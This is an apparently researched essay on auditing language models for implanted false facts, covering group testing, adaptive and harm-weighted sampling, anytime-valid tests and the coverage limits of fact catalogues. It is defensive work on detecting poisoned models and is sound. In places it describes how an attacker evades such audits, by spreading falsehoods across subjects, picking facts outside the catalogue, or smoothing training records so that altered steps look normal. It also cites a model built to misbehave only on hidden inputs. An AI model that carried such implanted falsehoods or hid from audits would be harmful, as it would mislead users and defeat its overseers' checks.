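In the 1940s, the US Army screened large numbers of conscripts for syphilis. The blood test was accurate but the disease was rare, so nearly every result was negative and doctors learned little from each one. In 1943, Robert Dorfman proposed that laboratories mix blood from a group of soldiers and test the mixture. If the result is negative, nobody in the group has syphilis. If it is positive, at least one soldier does, and the laboratory tests each member separately.

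This was the start of group testing, the field that Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett survey in *Group Testing* (2026). If k of N items are defective, the best pool size for Dorfman's scheme is √(N/k), and the total number of tests is at most about 2√(Nk). In the running example (N = 10,000, k = 10), each pool would hold 32 facts. The auditor would test 313 pools, find at most ten positive, and then test at most 320 facts individually. Identifying all ten implanted facts would take at most 633 tests, compared with nearly 10,000 single probes.

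### The fewest tests that can identify ten facts

Better schemes than Dorfman's exist, but none can go below a limit called the counting bound. Each test has two possible results, so T tests can come out in 2^T different ways. If two different sets of corrupted facts gave the same results, the auditor couldn't tell them apart. The number of possible outcomes must therefore be at least as large as the number of possible sets:

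T ≥ log₂ (number of ways to choose k facts from N)

There are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose ten facts from 10,000. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 111.1, so the auditor needs at least 112 tests. Accepting a small chance of failure hardly lowers this minimum. Aldridge and colleagues show that with T tests, the chance of success is at most 2^T divided by the number of possible sets. With 100 tests, that is less than 0.05%.

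### Halving the pool

Binary splitting comes close to the bound. The auditor tests a pool, and if it is positive, tests half of it to find out which half to search next. Suppose there are 16 facts and number 11 is corrupted:

| Test | Facts in the pool | Result | Facts still under suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 16 | Positive | 1 to 16 |
| 2 | 1 to 8 | Negative | 9 to 16 |
| 3 | 9 to 12 | Positive | 9 to 12 |
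| 4 | 9 and 10 | Negative | 11 and 12 |
| 5 | 11 | Positive | 11 |

A negative result is as useful as a positive one. After test 2, the auditor knows the corrupted fact is in the other half without testing that half. Doubling the number of facts adds only one more test.

To find several corrupted facts, the auditor removes each one after finding it and starts again with the rest. For the running example, this takes at most 151 tests, even if the auditor doesn't know k. But most of the early tests in each round are wasted, because a pool of thousands of facts is almost certain to be positive while several corrupted facts remain. Frank Hwang improved the method by starting with smaller pools. If the auditor first divides the catalogue into ten groups of 1,000 and searches each separately, 120 tests are enough, only eight more than the counting bound.

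### Fixed pools and unreliable results

Binary splitting is adaptive, so each pool depends on earlier results. In a non-adaptive design, the auditor fixes all the pools beforehand and can run them at the same time. Each fact goes into many overlapping pools. A simple way to read the results is to clear every fact that appears in at least one negative pool and treat the rest as corrupted.

Fixed pools are much less efficient if the auditor needs certainty. A formula quoted by Aldridge and colleagues gives an upper bound of about 2,600 pools for a design that always identifies up to ten corrupted facts among 10,000. If a small chance of error is acceptable, fixed pools can do nearly as well as adaptive ones. For very large catalogues, they reach the counting bound if k grows no faster than about N^0.41. The running example has k = N^0.25, which is within that range, but a catalogue of 10,000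 is too small for the limit to hold exactly.

These results assume that tests never err. Scarlett (2018), in *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing*, considers tests that each give the wrong result with probability ρ, independently of one another. The counting bound then has to be divided by

1 + ρ log₂ ρ + (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

which is the amount of information, in bits, that one unreliable test can provide. For the running example, the minimum rises from 112 tests to about 156 if 5% of results are wrong, 222 if 11% are, and 936 if 30% are. Simple binary splitting copes badly with such errors. With a 5% error rate, the chance that all five results in the 16-fact example are right is only 77%, and one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half.

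Scarlett's designs are more robust and need only two or three rounds. In the simplest, a first round of fixed pools produces a list of k suspects with a few mistakes. The auditor then tests each suspect individually several times and takes the majority result, while further pools search the rest of the catalogue for anything the first round missed. When defects are very rare, a refined version of this design comes close to the minimum number of tests.

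### Detection would need only one test

All these numbers are for identifying the implanted facts. An auditor who only wants to know whether the model is corrupted could put all 10,000 facts into one ideal pool and test it once. The test would come back positive whether the attacker had implanted one fact or ten. Without pooling, the auditor would need 9,500 probes to detect a single implanted fact with 95% confidence.

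So the theory leaves little to improve, and the whole difficulty is building the test. A laboratory can pool blood samples because one infected soldier's antigens are still there after mixing. Facts in a language model don't mix on their own, so the auditor has to ask a question whose answer depends on all the facts being tested, and the suspect model has to combine them.

Blood tests also have a version of this problem. Aldridge and colleagues note that a large volume of healthy blood could dilute the antigens below the level that the test can detect. The equivalent here is a sensitivity that falls as the pool grows. Write g for the number of facts in a pool and s_g for the chance that a pool with one implanted fact comes out positive. If there are no false alarms, the number of pools needed is about

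n ≈ N / (g × s_g) × (1 − β^(1/k))

as long as the pools don't have to cover the catalogue more than once. Pooling therefore saves tests whenever g × s_g is larger than the sensitivity of a single probe. That is quite a forgiving condition. If a single probe has a sensitivity of 0.6, as in the earlier illustration, pools of 20 need about 216 tests with no dilution, and 432 if dilution cuts the sensitivity to 0.3. Either is far below the 4,315 single probes. The saving disappears only if the sensitivity falls in proportion to 1/g.

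### Ten questions in one prompt

The easiest way to test several facts together is to put several questions in one prompt. Fang and colleagues do this in their fingerprint audit, which checks whether a hosted model is the one its seller claims. They send ten numerical questions at a time, all from one subject area, such as boiling points or drug half-lives, and ask for short numbered answers. A program then matches each answer to its question and grades it separately.

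They detected all 155 substitutions using audits in this format, so asking ten questions at once didn't prevent detection. Auditing each of the 16 models once cost $0.39 in total, including $0.24 for the 681 questions for Claude Opus 4.6, the most expensive model. They also used the method on six resellers of AI models, where 7 of 27 endpoints gave answers that didn't fit the advertised model. Six of the seven were advertised as Claude models. The whole survey cost about $10.

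But this is batching rather than pooling, because each graded answer still depends mainly on one fact. An auditor who needs 2,588 probes still has to ask 2,588 questions. Batches of ten would cut the number of requests to 259 and repeat the instructions less often, but the questions and answers would take as many tokens as before.

Sensitivity should fall only slowly with the size of the batch, since no answer has to summarise the others. The losses come from mix-ups. Fang and colleagues found that some models skipped a line, changed the order of the answers or refused one question while answering the rest. Their program repaired what it could and repeated the request when it couldn't tell which answer belonged to which question. Ten related questions can also influence one another's answers. (Feng and Stiller's results changed slightly even when they only processed separate prompts together.)

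Fang and colleagues warn that errors on related questions may be correlated, so their p-values may be too small because they treat every answer as independent. They suggest resampling whole subject areas or correcting for a smaller effective sample. In tests for implanted facts, correlated errors affect false alarms more than the chance of detection. If the auditor draws facts at random, ten implanted ones will seldom be in the same request. But one misaligned reply could make ten intact facts look corrupted.

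Batching matters more when a seller diverts only some requests to a cheaper model. Fang and colleagues simulated this from their recorded answers. The share of traffic that had to be diverted for 95% detection ranged from 5% to 50%, depending on the two models. They simulated diversion question by question, but in a real batched audit all ten questions in a request would go to the same model, so 667 questions would give only about 67 independent chances to catch a diversion.

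### "Are all these statements true?"

A real pool needs one answer that depends on every fact in it. The auditor could take 20 true statements from the answer key, such as "An adult may take at most 4 grams of acetaminophen a day", and ask the model whether all of them are true. A clean model should answer yes, while a model with an implanted belief that the limit is 6 grams should answer no.

The result depends on whether the model compares each statement with what it would have answered itself, and whether it lets one mismatch decide the reply. Both probably become less reliable as the list grows. Nobody appears to have measured how fast, but an assumption shows what is at stake. Suppose that a single statement exposes an implanted fact with probability 0.6, and that every further statement in the list reduces this by 1%:

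| Statements per pool | Sensitivity | Pools needed for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 4,315 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 473 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 262 |
| 50 | 0.37 | 142 |

An auditor could measure part of this curve by adding an ordinary false statement to some of the lists and recording how often the model objects. This would reveal a model that approves every long list, whether because it overlooks errors or because an attacker trained it to. It wouldn't measure sensitivity to implanted facts, since rejecting an obvious falsehood may be easier than rejecting a true statement because of an implanted belief. A shallow edit might change the model's answer to the direct question without changing its judgement of the statement.

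Dilution is also worst in the first test of binary splitting, which uses the largest pool and is the only test that matters for detection. Later pools are smaller, so their tests are more reliable, but the search reaches them only if the first pool tests positive.

Without an answer key, the auditor could list the model's own earlier answers and ask whether they are all correct. This test is much weaker because the corrupted model would have to identify its own false answer, and models fine-tuned on plausible falsehoods mostly fail to do that even when asked to look for an error.

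A probe could also ask how many of the statements are false. A count gives more information than a yes or no, and testing with counts is called quantitative group testing. By a formula in Soleymani and Javidi's *Learning to Ask* (2025), identifying ten facts among 10,000 with fixed pools would take at least about 60 counts, roughly half the 112 tests in the yes-or-no case. For adaptive pools, the lower bound is about 30. But the model has to find every mismatch and count them correctly, whereas a yes-or-no question only requires it to notice one.

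### Questions that combine several facts

An auditor can also ask for a result that the model must calculate from several facts. The answer to "What do the maximum daily doses of these five drugs add up to, in grams?" changes if any one of the five doses is wrong. The question "Which of these five drugs has the highest maximum dose?" also involves all five doses, but a false dose changes the answer only if it changes which drug has the highest.

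The result of a question that combines several facts depends on whether the model recalls every fact, uses the implanted value and calculates correctly. A model fine-tuned on the falsehood will probably use it, judging by tests on downstream tasks, but a model with a shallow edit may not. Each added fact also increases the chance of an error unrelated to the implanted one. If the model naturally gets 5% of doses wrong, the sum of five doses will be wrong about 23% of the time, even if its arithmetic is correct.

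The model's arithmetic is more reliable when it writes out its working, but then the five doses appear in the reply and the auditor can check each one. This makes the question a batch of five ordinary probes, and the sum is unnecessary. If the auditor forbids the working, the question still pools the five facts into one test, but the pool has to stay small because adding fifty remembered numbers in one step tests arithmetic more than knowledge.

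### Natural errors limit the size of the pool

Natural errors would be a problem even if the model judged long lists perfectly. In Scarlett's analysis, wrong results are random, so a repeated test may well come out right. But a language model's natural errors are often stable. Fang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 consistently gave 269,325 for a number in combinatorics whose true value is 3,416,930. A pool that includes such a fact will test positive every time, so in group testing a natural error is another defective item.

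If the model gets 5% of the catalogue wrong by itself, the auditor is looking for about 510 wrong answers instead of ten. The counting bound rises from 112 tests to about 2,900, and after testing, the ten implanted facts would still be mixed in with 500 natural errors.

Natural errors also limit the useful size of a pool. If a clean model gets each fact wrong with probability e, a pool of g facts is positive with probability 1 − (1 − e)^g. At a 5% error rate, this is 51% for a pool of 14. A test that is positive half the time is ideal for identifying every error but nearly useless for detecting corruption. Dividing the catalogue into 714 pools of 14 would produce about 366 positive pools from a clean model, with a standard deviation of 13. Ten implanted facts would add about five positive pools, which is less than half the standard deviation.

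The pool size at which half of all pools are positive without any corruption depends on how often a sound fact looks wrong:

| Sound facts that look wrong | Facts per pool |
|---|---|
| 20% | 3 |
| 5% | 14 |
| 1% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 693 |

An auditor with a reference model can move down this table by pooling only facts that the reference model gets right. If the attacker edited ten facts and changed nothing else, the auditor would get hardly any false alarms, and only dilution would limit the size of the pools.

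### When individual testing is best

If too many items are defective, pooling doesn't save any tests at all, even with perfect results. The threshold comes from comparing one pool of two facts with two separate probes. Suppose each fact is wrong with probability q, independently of the others, and the auditor tests the pair together first:

- With probability (1 − q)², both facts are right, and one test is enough.
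- With probability q(1 − q), the first fact is right and the second is wrong. The pair tests positive, the first fact tests negative, and the second must be the wrong one, which makes two tests.
- With probability q, the first fact is wrong. The auditor still has to test the second, which makes three.

The average is 1 + 3q − q² tests. This equals two, the number needed to test the two items separately, when q = (3 − √5)/2, or about 38%. Peter Ungar proved in 1960 that above this threshold no pooling scheme beats testing each item individually, as Hintze, Krieg and colleagues recount in *Noisy Linear Group Testing Exact Thresholds and Efficient Algorithms* (2024). Aldridge and colleagues report a proof that, when the number of defective items is known and no error is allowed, pooling doesn't help above 36.9%, and a conjecture that it stops helping at one third.

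Ten implanted facts are far below this threshold, but natural errors on difficult questions could exceed it. The savings are modest even at error rates well below it. To find every wrong answer in a catalogue with 5% errors, Dorfman's scheme with pools of five takes about 4,260 tests on average instead of 10,000. With 20% errors, the best pool size is three, and the scheme takes about 8,210 tests on average.

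These savings also require adaptive testing. When the defective share stays constant as the catalogue grows, no fixed set of pools can beat individual testing, however small the share is. Hintze and colleagues calculated that if the results are also unreliable, the number of tests needed to classify every item correctly grows as N ln N, faster than the catalogue size N. Classifying almost every item takes far fewer tests.

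### Would pooling be worth the trouble?

Nobody appears to have used group testing to audit what a language model knows. In the closest work, Soleymani and Javidi instead trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to choose the pools in quantitative group testing. With eight defective items, it averaged 4.30 tests per stage of the search, compared with 5.05 for the best earlier method.

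In a simple first experiment, researchers could implant one false fact, place the matching true statement in lists of 1, 10, 50 and 200 statements, and record how often the model objects. Repeating this with a model without the implanted fact would give the false-alarm rate at each list length.

Pooling may save little, though, because it reduces the cheapest part of the audit. At Roodman and Bye's price, asking all 4,315 questions separately costs less than two dollars, and the auditor would still need an answer key to write the lists of true statements. Pooling would help mainly where the model under test is expensive to run or its host limits the number of requests. Similarly, pooled Covid testing was attractive while laboratory tests were scarce, and the University of Cambridge screened its students in pools of about eight, but the method never became very widespread, partly because people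 could soon buy cheap home tests.

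## Does it help to choose the probes adaptively?

An auditor could use the first hundred answers to choose the next question, or could start with the facts an attacker would most want to change. Either approach can save many probes if the implanted facts follow a pattern, but neither is better than random choice if the attacker avoids patterns.

### The worst case

Suppose an attacker implants one false fact in a catalogue of N. The attacker knows the auditor's plan, but not the random numbers the auditor will draw. Even with perfect probes, no plan of n probes can guarantee more than an n/N chance of catching the false fact:

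1. Imagine running the plan on a clean model, and let pᵢ be the probability that the auditor probes fact i at some point. The auditor asks at most n questions, so these probabilities add up to at most n.
2. Their average is therefore at most n/N, and at least one fact has a pᵢ no higher than the average. The attacker corrupts that fact.
3. Until the auditor probes it, the corrupted model gives the same answers as the clean one, so the auditor makes the same choices. The chance of ever reaching the false fact is still pᵢ, which is at most n/N.

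Uniform random choice gives every fact a probability of exactly n/N, so it achieves the best possible guarantee.

The same reasoning covers ten implanted facts. If the attacker places them at random, every answer before the first hit is "sound", so the auditor learns nothing about where to look next. An adaptive plan then works like a list written in advance, and n different probes miss all ten with the hypergeometric probability. No plan can do better against the worst placement than it does on average against random ones (Yao's principle). The 2,588 probes of the running example are therefore the minimum for an auditor who wants a 95% guarantee against any placement.

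Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a similar result for models that misbehave only on a hidden set of inputs. A hash function assigns each input a random-looking number between 0 and 1, and the model misbehaves wherever the number is below ε. The function comes from a family in which the numbers for any m inputs are independent, so each new query hits the hidden set with probability ε, whatever the evaluator has learned from earlier ones. Summed over m queries, the probability that at least one hits the set is at most mε, however the evaluator chooses them.

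For ε = 0.001 and 300 queries, this bound is 30%, slightly above the exact chance of 26%. Beyond 1,000 queries, mε exceeds 1 and the bound is useless, so it mainly shows that clever questioning can't make small audits succeed. Srivastava also derives a limit on how well such an evaluator can estimate a model's risk, and has a separate cryptographic result about triggers that no feasible search could find. The paper leaves open whether adaptive questioning helps with less hostile models.

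### Do implanted facts follow a pattern?

A hash function scatters the corrupted inputs regardless of their meaning. A person who implants false facts usually has a purpose, such as promoting a drug or discouraging vaccination, so the facts are likely to concern the same subject. An attacker who expects an auditor to look for related falsehoods can spread them across subjects, but may lose some of the intended effect.

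Nobody appears to have measured how implanted facts cluster in real attacks. The evidence on natural errors is better. In *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) searched 28.8 million Wikipedia paragraphs for facts that language models get wrong. They started with 40 random paragraphs and had a language model write 25 questions about each. If the model under test got more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, the next round used the paragraphs most similar to that one. Eight models got an average of 38% of the questions found this way wrong, compared with 30% for AutoBencher, an earlier method that also looks for difficult questions.

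Errors therefore cluster enough to guide a search. But a search that follows wrong answers leads to subjects the model never learned well, where an attacker has no particular reason to put false facts. *FACT-AUDIT* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which has language models write new fact-checking tests aimed at a model's weak points, and *ProbeLLM* (2026), which uses a fixed budget to find recurring kinds of failure, have the same problem. An auditor with a reference model could adapt these methods to follow disagreements between the reference model and the audited one instead of errors.

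Searching near a hit also comes too late to help with detection, as Feng and Stiller's experiment with planted secrets showed, but it can help a great deal with identification. Suppose all ten implanted facts are in one subject with 1,000 questions. Random probes find the first at about question 909 on average, and by then the auditor has asked about 91 of the subject's questions. Asking the remaining 909 or so finds the other nine false facts, for a total of about 1,800 probes instead of 9,949. However, the auditor can't be sure that there are none in other subjects.

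### What a good guess is worth

Before the first hit, the auditor can use a guess about where the false facts are by dividing the catalogue into groups, called strata, and sampling some more heavily than others. Dividing the catalogue doesn't help much if the auditor samples every group equally. With ten subjects of 1,000 facts each, asking 259 questions from every subject (2,590 in all) gives about the same chance of detection as asking 2,588 drawn from the whole catalogue.

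The benefit comes from sampling unevenly. Suppose the auditor can afford only 1,000 probes and suspects one of the ten subjects, say drug doses. The auditor could spend 300 probes there and 700 on the other nine subjects. If all ten implanted facts are in a single subject, the chance of detection is:

| Plan | All ten are about drug doses | All ten are in another subject, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
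| 1,000 probes spread evenly | 65% | 65% |
| 300 on drug doses, 700 elsewhere | 97% | about 55% |

The uneven plan is therefore better if the auditor thinks there is at least a one-in-four chance that the attack concerns drug doses. If the attack concerns another subject, the chance of detecting it is only modestly lower, because the other subjects still get most of the probes.

Neyman allocation, a standard way of dividing a sample among strata, is designed to give the most precise estimate of average accuracy rather than to detect a few false facts. It sets the number of questions from stratum h in proportion to N_h × σ_h, where N_h is the number of questions in the stratum and σ_h is the standard deviation of their scores. Since σ_h is unknown before testing, *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates it by having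 a smaller model answer each question ten times and measuring how well its answers agree. Compared with uniform sampling, this method reduced the squared error of the accuracy estimate by up to 28%, and reached the same precision with 22.9% fewer graded answers on average.

This allocation could be worse than uniform sampling for finding implanted facts. If a model without tampering gets 20% of hard questions and 2% of easy ones wrong, the standard deviations are 0.40 and 0.14, so each hard question is nearly three times as likely to be chosen as each easy one. But an attacker could put the false facts among the easy questions, and an auditor should check those anyway because a wrong answer to an easy question is better evidence of tampering.

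### Sampling in proportion to harm

Election auditors have a method that needs no guess about which precincts an attacker chose. It uses the fact that some precincts are worth more to an attacker than others. Rivest (2007), in *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*, assumes that the attacker knows the auditing rule and must corrupt precincts with at least C votes in total to change the winner. If every precinct were equally likely to be audited, the attacker would corrupt a few of the largest. Rivest proposes auditing each precinct independently with probability

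p = 1 − exp(−v/w)

where v is the number of votes in the precinct and w is a number that sets how strict the audit is. A corrupted precinct then escapes with probability exp(−v/w). Multiplying these probabilities for all the corrupted precincts adds up their votes in the exponent, so the chance of catching at least one is at least

1 − exp(−C/w)

whichever precincts the attacker picks. One precinct of 1,000 votes is exactly as risky to corrupt as two of 500. Setting w to about C/3 gives a 95% chance of detection, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three.

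Rivest tried the rule on an Ohio congressional district with 640 precincts, each with between 132 and 1,637 votes. With a 1% margin of victory and an audit of 19 precincts, the rule had a 38% chance of catching fraud large enough to change the result, compared with 18% for choosing precincts uniformly at random. Part of the difference came from counting more ballots, since the rule favours large precincts, but a uniform audit of the same number of ballots still had only a 20% chance.

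In an audit for implanted facts, v can be a score for the harm a wrong answer would do, and C the total harm an attacker needs. Suppose 1,000 facts in the catalogue score 10, the other 9,000 score 1, and the auditor wants to catch any attack with a total score of at least 30. The attacker could corrupt three high-scoring facts or thirty low-scoring ones. Under the rule, w is about 10, and the auditor probes 63% of the high-scoring facts and 9.5% of the low-scoring ones, or about 1,490 questions on average. Uniform sampling would need about 6,300 questions, because the attacker would choose three high-scoring facts.

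This saving depends on the scores. An attacker with an aim the auditor didn't anticipate may find a fact that matters but has a score of only 1. The rule also can't avoid the many probes needed to find a single false fact. If one wrong dose is harmful enough by itself, its score equals C, and the auditor must probe 95% of all equally harmful facts.

### What happens when the ranking is wrong

An experiment on a related problem in *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) measured how much a good suspicion ranking helps an auditor and how much a bad one hinders. The paper's system, ReplayAudit, checks training records instead of facts. A client pays a provider to fine-tune a model, and the provider might skip some of the work or change the settings. The provider must seal a record of every training step before learning which steps the auditor will check. The auditor then reruns those steps from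 saved copies of the model and compares the results with the records.

The auditor ranks the steps by how unusual two recorded numbers are: the change in the model's training error and the size of the update to its weights. The most unusual 15% of steps get about 80% of the checks, and the rest of the checks are spread over all the remaining steps. Xia and colleagues altered some steps in training runs of 100 steps, then calculated how many checks would give a 90% chance of selecting at least one altered step:

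| Altered steps | Number among the 15 most unusual | Checks, uniform | Checks, using the ranking | Change in median audit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with four times the learning rate | 2 | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| 10 with four times the learning rate | 5 | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| 5 with the update skipped | 0 | 37 | 46 | +38% |

The learning rate controls how far each step moves the weights, so quadrupling it tends to leave a visible trace in the records. Most skipped updates did not stand out. An auditor could not have planned the budgets in the table, because Xia and colleagues calculated them knowing which steps they had altered. They measured the audit times on a single unaltered run.

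The wrong ranking added only nine checks because the suspicious group was small. The auditor checked all 15 steps in that group and used the other 31 checks on the remaining 85 steps. In the running example, suppose 1,500 facts are marked as suspicious. The same design would need about 810 probes for a 95% chance of detection if five of the ten implanted facts were among them, and about 3,700 if none were. Uniform sampling would need 2,588 in either case.

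An attacker who can influence the ranking can make it fail. In a longer run of 200 steps, the ranking reduced the number of checks from 74 to 19 for steps with a higher learning rate. But when Xia and colleagues smoothed the recorded numbers at the altered steps, none of those steps ranked as suspicious, and the audit needed 92 checks. Similarly, an attacker who knows that auditors concentrate on drug doses can corrupt other facts.

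### Why an auditor can't stop at any time

An adaptive auditor will also want to use the results to decide when to stop. This is harmless with perfect probes, because one hit proves that the model contains an implanted false fact. But if probes sometimes give false alarms, stopping this way can make an ordinary confidence bound wrong much more often than its stated error rate implies.

Suppose a clean model raises false alarms on 1% of questions. After every probe, the auditor calculates a 95% lower bound on the alarm rate, and fails the model as soon as the bound rises above 1%. One alarm in the first five probes is enough to fail it, as are two in the first 35. If the auditor checked only once, at a sample size chosen beforehand, a clean model would fail at most 5% of the time. Checking after every probe gives it more chances to fail, so the probability that it has failed reaches 8.3% by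 the 35th probe and keeps rising. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking an ordinary test will eventually reject even a true hypothesis.

An anytime-valid test keeps its error rate no matter when the auditor stops. The simplest kind works like a series of bets against the claim that the model is clean. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each probe by

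(probability of the result if the model is corrupted) / (probability of the result if it is clean)

Suppose the auditor is betting that the alarm rate in some subject is 10% instead of 1%. An alarm multiplies the stake by 0.10/0.01, or 10. A probe without an alarm multiplies it by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. For a clean model the average multiplier is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.91, which is 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain anything. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that a stake built up from such fair bets ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore fail the model whenever the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of failing a clean one:

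| Results | Stake afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 |
| 10 probes without an alarm | 0.39 |
| 1 alarm | 3.86 |
| 5 probes without an alarm | 2.39 |
| 1 alarm | 23.9 (the model fails) |

Two alarms are enough if they come within 18 probes, and three if they come within 44. This is essentially Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential test, as *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) explains, but without a rule for declaring the model clean.

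The auditor can also choose each question based on earlier answers, as long as a clean model's alarm rate is at most 1% for every question the auditor might choose. An auditor who moves towards difficult subjects, where natural errors are more common, breaks this condition and may wrongly flag clean models too often.

### The price of being able to stop

*Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) gives a similar method for a finite list such as a catalogue. Before the audit, the auditor assigns a probability to every possible number of corrupted facts. As results come in, the auditor updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule and rules out any number whose probability has fallen to a twentieth or less of its starting value. There is at least a 95% probability that the auditor never rules out the true number at any point in the audit, even if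 the starting probabilities were badly wrong.

The starting probabilities affect how many probes the audit takes. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest equal probabilities for someone who has no idea of the answer. In the running example, this would put most of the probability on models with thousands of false facts, so an auditor who got no hits would need about 6,900 probes to rule out ten implanted facts. Starting with a 50% probability that the model is clean reduces this to about 3,080, and starting with 99% reduces it to about 2,600, almost the same as the fixed plan.

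Anytime-valid methods can also use a suspicion ranking without relying on it. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) estimates the share of a company's reported money that is misstated. The auditor is more likely to check large transactions, and can also use scores from an AI system that predicts which ones are wrong. One version of the method measures how well the scores match the results so far and ignores them if they don't. This version would probably not help much with ten implanted facts, because the auditor would have almost no hits to learn from before the audit ended.

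### An adaptive audit of language models

Zhou and colleagues used the betting approach to look for groups of questions that a model answers badly. After every graded answer, they retrained a small set of neural networks to predict where the model would fail, and used the predictions to choose the next question. In their most successful version, the auditor also learned what failure rate to bet on, and divided the stake among many possible starting points in case it took a while to find a subject on which the model was weak.

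The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions and simulated a model that was unusually bad at chemistry. The adaptive auditors detected the weakness much more often than auditors who sampled evenly across subjects or who used a separate set of 30 questions to decide where to look. An auditor who already knew which group was weak needed about 15 to 25 questions. None of the methods reported a weakness in a simulated model that had none.

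In the second experiment, a real system extracted information about patients' housing, substance use and other circumstances from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The adaptive auditor learned to sample the weak categories more heavily without being told which they were.

Zhou and colleagues ran a second test that let an auditor pass a model after a minimum number of questions. Auditors with poor sampling plans often passed models that had a serious weakness. A pass meant only that those auditors were unlikely to find the weakness, so passing an adaptive audit is weak evidence if the audit chooses its questions poorly.

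The weak groups in these experiments were much larger than a handful of implanted facts. Zhou and colleagues looked for groups that made up at least 5% of the questions, which would be 500 facts in the running example. Even if all ten implanted facts were in one such group, they would lower its accuracy by only two percentage points, whereas the simulated weaknesses were 8 to 60 points below the required accuracy. Detecting a drop from 90% to 88% by counting errors would take about 1,900 independent questions, nearly four times as many as the group contains.

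## What if the auditor cannot list the facts that matter?

In every plan so far, the auditor draws questions from a catalogue that contains all the implanted facts. Real catalogues have gaps, so an auditor can ask every listed question and still miss a falsehood outside the catalogue, unless one of those questions falls within that falsehood's footprint.

### The ceiling on detection

Suppose each implanted fact has a chance c of being in the catalogue, independently of the others. This chance is the catalogue's coverage. All k facts lie outside the catalogue with probability (1 − c)^k, so an auditor who asks every question, with perfect probes, detects the corruption with probability

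1 − (1 − c)^k

| Coverage (c) | One implanted fact | Three | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3.0% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 10% | 27.1% | 65.1% |
| 25% | 25% | 57.8% | 94.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 99.9% |
| 95% | 95% | 99.99% | over 99.99% |

More probes can't raise these figures, because the auditor has no questions left to ask.

An auditor who only samples the catalogue detects a given fact with probability c × n/N, where c is the chance that the catalogue lists the fact and n/N is the fraction of the catalogue sampled. In the running example, a 95% chance of detection takes about 2,590 probes, or 25.9% of the catalogue, at full coverage and about 5,180 at 50% coverage. At 25.9% coverage the auditor must probe all 10,000 entries, and at lower coverage even that gives less than a 95% chance of detection.

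Assuming independence favors the auditor. If all ten falsehoods concern one obscure drug, the catalogue probably lists most of them or none, and at 10% coverage the chance of detection falls from 65% towards 10%. An attacker who has seen the catalogue can reduce the chance to zero by choosing ten facts outside it.

### Where a catalogue can come from

A knowledge graph is a database of facts stored as subject, relation and object, so a program can easily turn its entries into questions. Wikidata, which volunteers edit, is the largest that anyone can download. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, compare its size with that of two other public graphs and of GPTKB v1.5, a graph extracted from the language model GPT-4.1. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) describes a smaller successor that separates different things with the same name. The last two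 columns below assume that the graph lists all ten implanted facts, that probes are perfect and that each question costs $0.0004, Roodman and Bye's price:

| Knowledge graph | Entities | Facts | Probes for 95% detection | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | 113 million | 1.62 billion | 419 million | $168,000 |
| YAGO 4.5 | 50 million | 140 million | 36 million | $14,500 |
| GPTKB v1.5 | 6.1 million | 100 million | 26 million | $10,400 |
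| DBpedia | 3.8 million | 75 million | 19 million | $7,800 |
| GPTKB 2.0 | 1.6 million | 38.4 million | 9.9 million | $4,000 |

Wikidata had grown to more than 123 million entries by October 2026. A government or a large company could still afford to audit a model against all of them.

Wikidata's size is a poor guide to its coverage, though. Scholarly articles make up 38% of its entities and astronomical objects another 7%, according to Ghosh and colleagues. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) reports that 36.8% of a sample of 1,000 entities from GPTKB 2.0 were not in Wikidata. The language model may have invented some of them, but the result suggests that Wikidata's gaps are mostly among obscure subjects. Of the missing entities, 62.5% occurred only once in GPTKB 2.0, compared with 55.6% of all its entities. A graph of simple triples is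 also unlikely to supply conditional facts, such as the maximum dose of a drug for someone with kidney disease who already takes another drug.

Language models can write the catalogue instead. To build GPTKB, researchers asked a model for everything it knew about one subject, as triples, then asked about every new name in the reply, and so on. Version 1.5 cost over $14,000. It is 91.5% English because the prompts were in English. In a random sample of 1,000 of its entities, 60.0% belonged to the humanities, 23.8% to the arts and none to health. By the rule of three, health could still account for up to 0.3% of the entities, or about 18,000, and some medical entries may be filed under other headings. Even so, such a catalogue is not a reliable way to find a wrong dose.

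If the suspect model writes its own catalogue of facts, the implanted falsehoods may appear in it, so the auditor would not have to guess their subjects. But they would be hard to recognise. Ghosh and colleagues put the accuracy of GPTKB v1.5, one such catalogue, at 75%, so ten implanted falsehoods in it would be among roughly 25 million other errors.

Logs of users' questions cover what people actually ask, and a falsehood that nobody asks about does little harm. But logs leave out rare questions that can become important, such as the dose of an antidote to an uncommon poison. If one question in a million concerns that antidote, a log of 10,000 questions has a 1% chance of including one. Logs also contain no questions about a drug that went on sale last week.

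Experts can fill some of these gaps by listing the errors that would do the most harm. A pharmacist would think of the antidote, for example, and an auditor can easily probe every item on a list of a few hundred. Such a list works well against an attacker who wants to kill patients, but much less well against one whose aim the experts didn't consider, such as making a competitor's drug look slightly less effective.

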